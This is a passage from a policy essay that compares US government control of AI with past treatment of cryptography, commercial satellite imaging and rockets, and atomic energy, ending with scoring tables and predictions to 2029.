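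Dependence on American companies explains the policies of Britain and the Emirates better than those of the EU. A British law that forced companies to submit their models might have lost the institute the goodwill it relied on, and the Emirates accepted American security terms because they had no other source of comparable chips. The EU depends on the same companies but still threatens them with large fines. It can do so because no large developer wants to give up the EU's roughly 450 million consumers.

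Washington has tried to weaken that advantage. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and three months later the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. The timing suggests American pressure, but the Commission blamed late technical standards, and European companies had also asked for a delay. The delay covers rules that apply to thousands of European businesses, but not the duties that fall mainly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

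## Cryptography and commercial space as closer precedents

The US government first treated strong encryption and communications satellites, like atomic energy, as military technologies. It classed them as weapons for export purposes, then let private companies sell most of them. Officials used several tools that they later applied to AI, including export licences, voluntary review and large government purchases.

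### Ciphers on the munitions list

Until the mid-1970s the NSA did most advanced US work on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. University researchers then found ways for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The government treated ciphers with military uses as munitions, so exporting one required a licence under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how researchers in the new field of cryptography came into conflict with the NSA. In 1977 an NSA employee, giving only his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its next symposium might expose their authors to prosecution. The society held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. The NSA's director later cited a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted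 on his own. Around the same time, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, and on a cheap voice scrambler by three engineers in Seattle. Officials lifted both orders in 1978 after protests. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) saw the connection with atomic secrecy and examined secret patents, cryptography and restricted data in a single report.

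That year the Public Cryptography Study Group, which had nine members, mostly academics but also the NSA's general counsel, began looking for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency would explain its objections as far as it could. An author could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser, but nobody had to follow its decision.

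By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, which never happened. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through. Wallerstein doubted that the system would work in other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. AI research is far too large for such a system. But only a handful of companies release frontier models, each a few times a year, so reviewing models is more practical than reviewing papers.

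### Clipper, PGP and Bernstein

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced "a voluntary program" for secure telephones (ACM 1994). The telephones would contain the Clipper chip, which encrypted each call with a secret NSA cipher and attached a copy of the call's key that only the government could unlock. Two federal agencies would each hold half of what investigators needed to unlock it. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a user could forge the attachment after about 65,000 automated tries, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. Few private customers wanted the chip anyway, and the plan failed.

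Export rules had more effect. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export certain software with 40-bit keys, so Netscape made one version of its browser with 40-bit keys for foreigners and another with 128-bit keys for Americans. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, which is about 1.1 trillion for 40 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds, and trying every 128-bit key would take about 10²⁰ years.

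The rules were ineffective against individuals. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. In 1994 the State Department let a textbook containing printed source code be exported without a licence but required one for the same code on a disk.

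Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written and sued in 1995 after officials told him he needed a licence. The trial judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, then never reheard it because the government changed the rules first. A company that wants to publish model weights could cite Bernstein's case, but the panel relied on programmers reading source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of weights for that purpose.

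In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules, the same rules Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic's models in 2026. He stated in the order that exports could harm national security even if foreign companies sold comparable products. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 such products from 35 countries. On 14 January 2000 the government let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after one technical review. Diffie and Landau report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the industry saw this as a victory after a long struggle.

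### Pictures from space

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 let private companies operate imaging satellites under a federal licence, and a 1994 directive from President Clinton encouraged them to sell sharper pictures. The government kept two main controls, a limit on resolution (the size of the smallest patch of ground an image can distinguish) and shutter control, the power to order a company to stop taking or selling pictures of an area.

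Foreign competition weakened the limits on satellite image resolution. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling sharper images of Israel than foreign companies offered, and for years the limit was 2 metres. According to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack, officials relaxed it to 0.4 metres after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already sold sharper images.

A May 2020 rule applied the same reasoning to all remote-sensing satellites. The draft had sorted satellites into "low risk" and "high risk", but officials dropped those categories because they saw little to gain from restricting pictures that foreigners already sold, according to The Space Review. NOAA, which issues the licences, describes the three tiers that replaced them in *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023). Tier 1, which has the fewest rules, is for satellites whose data is substantially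 the same as data sold by companies outside the American licensing system. Tier 2 is for data available only from other American licensees, and tier 3 is for data that nobody else sells. NOAA later removed many of the limits on tier 3, according to Breaking Defense.

The 2020 rule also bars the government from adding conditions to a licence after issuing it, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership in Commercial Satellite*. AI developers have no such protection. Anthropic, for example, released Fable on a Tuesday and received new conditions that Friday.

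Officials have never formally used shutter control, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available imaging time over Afghanistan on the only commercial satellite that took sharp enough pictures to be useful. During the Iran war of 2026 the government asked companies to withhold images. Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, held back new pictures of the Gulf for four days from 6 March, then for fourteen. On 4 April it told customers that the government had asked all providers to "voluntarily" withhold images of the region indefinitely.

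The request went further than the formal power allows, since restrictions under the 2020 rule must cover the smallest area for the shortest time. But Vantor, a competitor that also limited access, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to Al-Monitor (2026). SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet restored its service in July. But in late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that officials were asking companies to restrict images because Iran might use them to target American troops.

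### Satellites and rockets as exports and purchases

The United States loosened export controls on communications satellites, tightened them, then loosened them again. Clinton moved the satellites to the Commerce Department's rules in 1996. Two American companies then helped China investigate a failed rocket launch, and Congress concluded that this might have helped China improve its missiles. From March 1999 every satellite was again controlled as a munition, even if a foreign company already sold something similar. European manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without any American parts that needed a licence. Congress let the president relax the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites left the munitions list in 2014, but the ban on sending them to China stayed.

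The government became a customer for launches. From 2006 NASA paid SpaceX $396 million to help develop the Falcon 9 rocket and a cargo capsule, and SpaceX contributed a somewhat larger sum of its own. NASA estimated in 2011 that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4 billion to develop the rocket, compared with about $300 million for SpaceX. In April 2025 the Space Force awarded SpaceX and two competitors contracts worth $13.7 billion for about 54 launches.

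NASA owns none of SpaceX, and Elon Musk expected it to supply only about $1.1 billion of the company's $15.5 billion revenue in 2025, or 7%. But NASA depended on SpaceX's Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. In June 2025, after Donald Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, Musk said he would retire Dragon, but he backed down within hours. In 2026 the Pentagon was similarly dependent on a company it was in a dispute with, which supplied the only AI model on its classified networks.

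### The precedents on the six tests

The next table scores each technology by the government's strictest treatment of private work. It excludes the laboratories that the NSA and the agencies that run spy satellites owned throughout.

| Test | Atomic energy, 1946 | Commercial space | Cryptography | US AI, 2020 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Secrecy by law | Pass | Partial: limits on which images companies could sell | Partial: secrecy orders on private inventions | Fail |
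| Permission to build or release | Pass | Pass: licences for launches and imaging satellites | Partial: a licence to post source code online | Partial |
| State clearance of staff | Pass | Partial: licences to share designs with foreign staff | Partial: the same | Partial, for 18 days |
| Control of supply abroad | Pass | Partial | Partial: close to a pass before 1996 | Partial |
| Public funding | Pass | Partial: NASA paid nearly half the cost of an important rocket | Partial: federal grants for academic research | Fail |

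If a pass earns two points and a partial pass earns one, atomic energy scores 12, commercial space 6, cryptography 5 and AI 3. The equal weights are arbitrary, and a different judgement on one test could reverse the order of space and cryptography. But AI comes last even though it gets full credit for an order that lasted 18 days. Cryptography and space are closer precedents than atomic energy, and the government controlled both more tightly than it has controlled AI.

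Cryptography is the closest precedent for the voluntary review of AI models. In both 1981 and 2026, a security agency examined private work before release under a standard that outsiders could not check. The cryptographers got better terms because they could appeal to a committee on which the NSA's nominees were a minority.

Commercial space is a closer precedent than cryptography for the government's role as a customer. Leung (2019) found in *Who will governern artificial intelligence?* that the state had more influence over a technology when the industry relied more on government demand. Ballinger and Toombs (2026) similarly argue in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to* that imaging companies accept Washington's requests because the government is their biggest customer. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because it had so many other customers.

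In both cryptography and commercial space, the government relaxed its rules after foreign supply appeared. AI fits this pattern only loosely so far. The government has relaxed the chip limits, but mainly after Nvidia lobbied for it and with the government taking a share of the revenue, and the November 2026 rule tightened them again for rented chips. The exemption of open-weight models from the review framework fits better, since comparable Chinese models are free to download.

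Foreign supply is also less independent than it looks. In *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, Kelevitch (2026) notes that the United Arab Emirates has its own radar satellites but built them with a Finnish company. Finland is subject to EU export controls, and European authorities had already delayed some images of the Gulf of Oman at Washington's request. A country that trains its models on Nvidia chips similarly depends on Washington.

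### Where the precedents fail

Bernstein and Zimmermann each wrote a cipher program on an ordinary computer, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips. Even a run the size of GPT-4's, on 6,400 H100s for 90 days, would cost about $28 million at $2 per chip per hour, and newer models need far more. Officials can therefore control who trains a model, as they can with satellites but never could with ciphers. Once someone publishes the weights, though, copying them is as easy as copying PGP.

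Encryption and AI also differ in the harm they can do. Strong encryption can hide a terrorist's messages, but it does not write malicious code or help design a pathogen. The NSA mainly feared losing access to intelligence. Even in 1982, Wallerstein noted that too much secrecy could damage national security, because businesses needed good ciphers to protect their data. This argument also applies to AI models that find software flaws, but it is weaker because the same models can exploit those flaws. If AI becomes much more dangerous, officials will have a stronger reason to keep control of it than they had with encryption in 2000.

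Lutnick's June 2026 export order has no close equivalent in the history of cryptography or commercial space. It left even Anthropic's American customers without the models. Americans could buy strong encryption throughout the encryption dispute, and investigators never removed PGP from use. Planet stopped selling pictures of one region but continued to operate everywhere else. The order's short duration fits these milder precedents, but the order itself looks more like something the Atomic Energy Commission would have done.

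### Were the precedents chosen with hindsight?

This comparison, made in December 2026, includes cryptography and space because the government released them and they ended up in private hands, so their resemblance to AI is partly a result of the selection. A fairer test would use precedents chosen before the outcome was known.

Leung comes close to providing one. In a thesis of July 2019, before GPT-3, she studied aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography and used them to predict how the US government would treat AI. She left out atomic energy. Four of her predictions are now possible to check:

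- **The government would use export controls, with limited effect on software.** It did use them, on chips from 2022 and on two models in 2026. But anyone reasoning from atomic energy would have predicted export controls too.
- **AI companies would split over whether to work with the military.** They did in 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI and xAI accepted them. Leung expected the willing companies to be less visible ones with a record of defence work, which does not describe OpenAI.
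- **Researchers would lose influence over their employers.** This seems right. Google gave up a Pentagon contract after protests in 2018, but by 2026 the Pentagon was testing its models for classified work.
- **National security laws would increasingly restrict researchers' movement and publications, perhaps through review before publication.** This was mostly wrong for the United States by 2026. Companies restricted publication themselves, and the one order that stopped foreign researchers from using their employer's models lasted less than three weeks.

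The second prediction is the most useful, because atomic contractors could not set terms for how the government used their work. One thesis is a small sample, though, and Leung deliberately predicted only what usually happens, so she would have missed an exception.

### Predictions for 2027 onward

The three precedents lead to different expectations. The next table gives them a deadline, the end of 2029.

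| | Atomic energy | Cryptography | Commercial space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Congress require a licence to release a frontier model? | Yes, for every such model | No, and review stays voluntary | Yes, with few conditions on models that have a foreign equal |
| What happens if a foreign model matches the best American one? | Controls on American models stay or tighten | Officials resist, then lift most export limits within about three years | Officials lift the limits on comparable models and keep them on better ones |
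| What happens if an American company publishes weights that officials consider dangerous? | Prosecution and prison | An investigation, no conviction, and a lawsuit about free speech | The company risks losing its licence |
| How does the government get a company to hold something back? | By statute | By export rules | By a request to a company that wants its business |

The first row will be the easiest to check, because several bills already before Congress would create a licence. A law that requires approval for every advanced model would follow the atomic precedent, but one that exempts models no better than what foreigners offer would follow the satellite rule of 2020.

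A terrorist attack would be a harder test. Cryptography policy faced that test in 2001, less than two years after the US government relaxed its rules. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that one senator called for guaranteed government access to encrypted messages but soon dropped the idea, and the relaxed rules survived. By then American banks and shops relied on strong encryption, and the attackers had not needed it. Congress would be much less likely to leave the rules alone if AI helped carry out an attack rather than just hide the plans.
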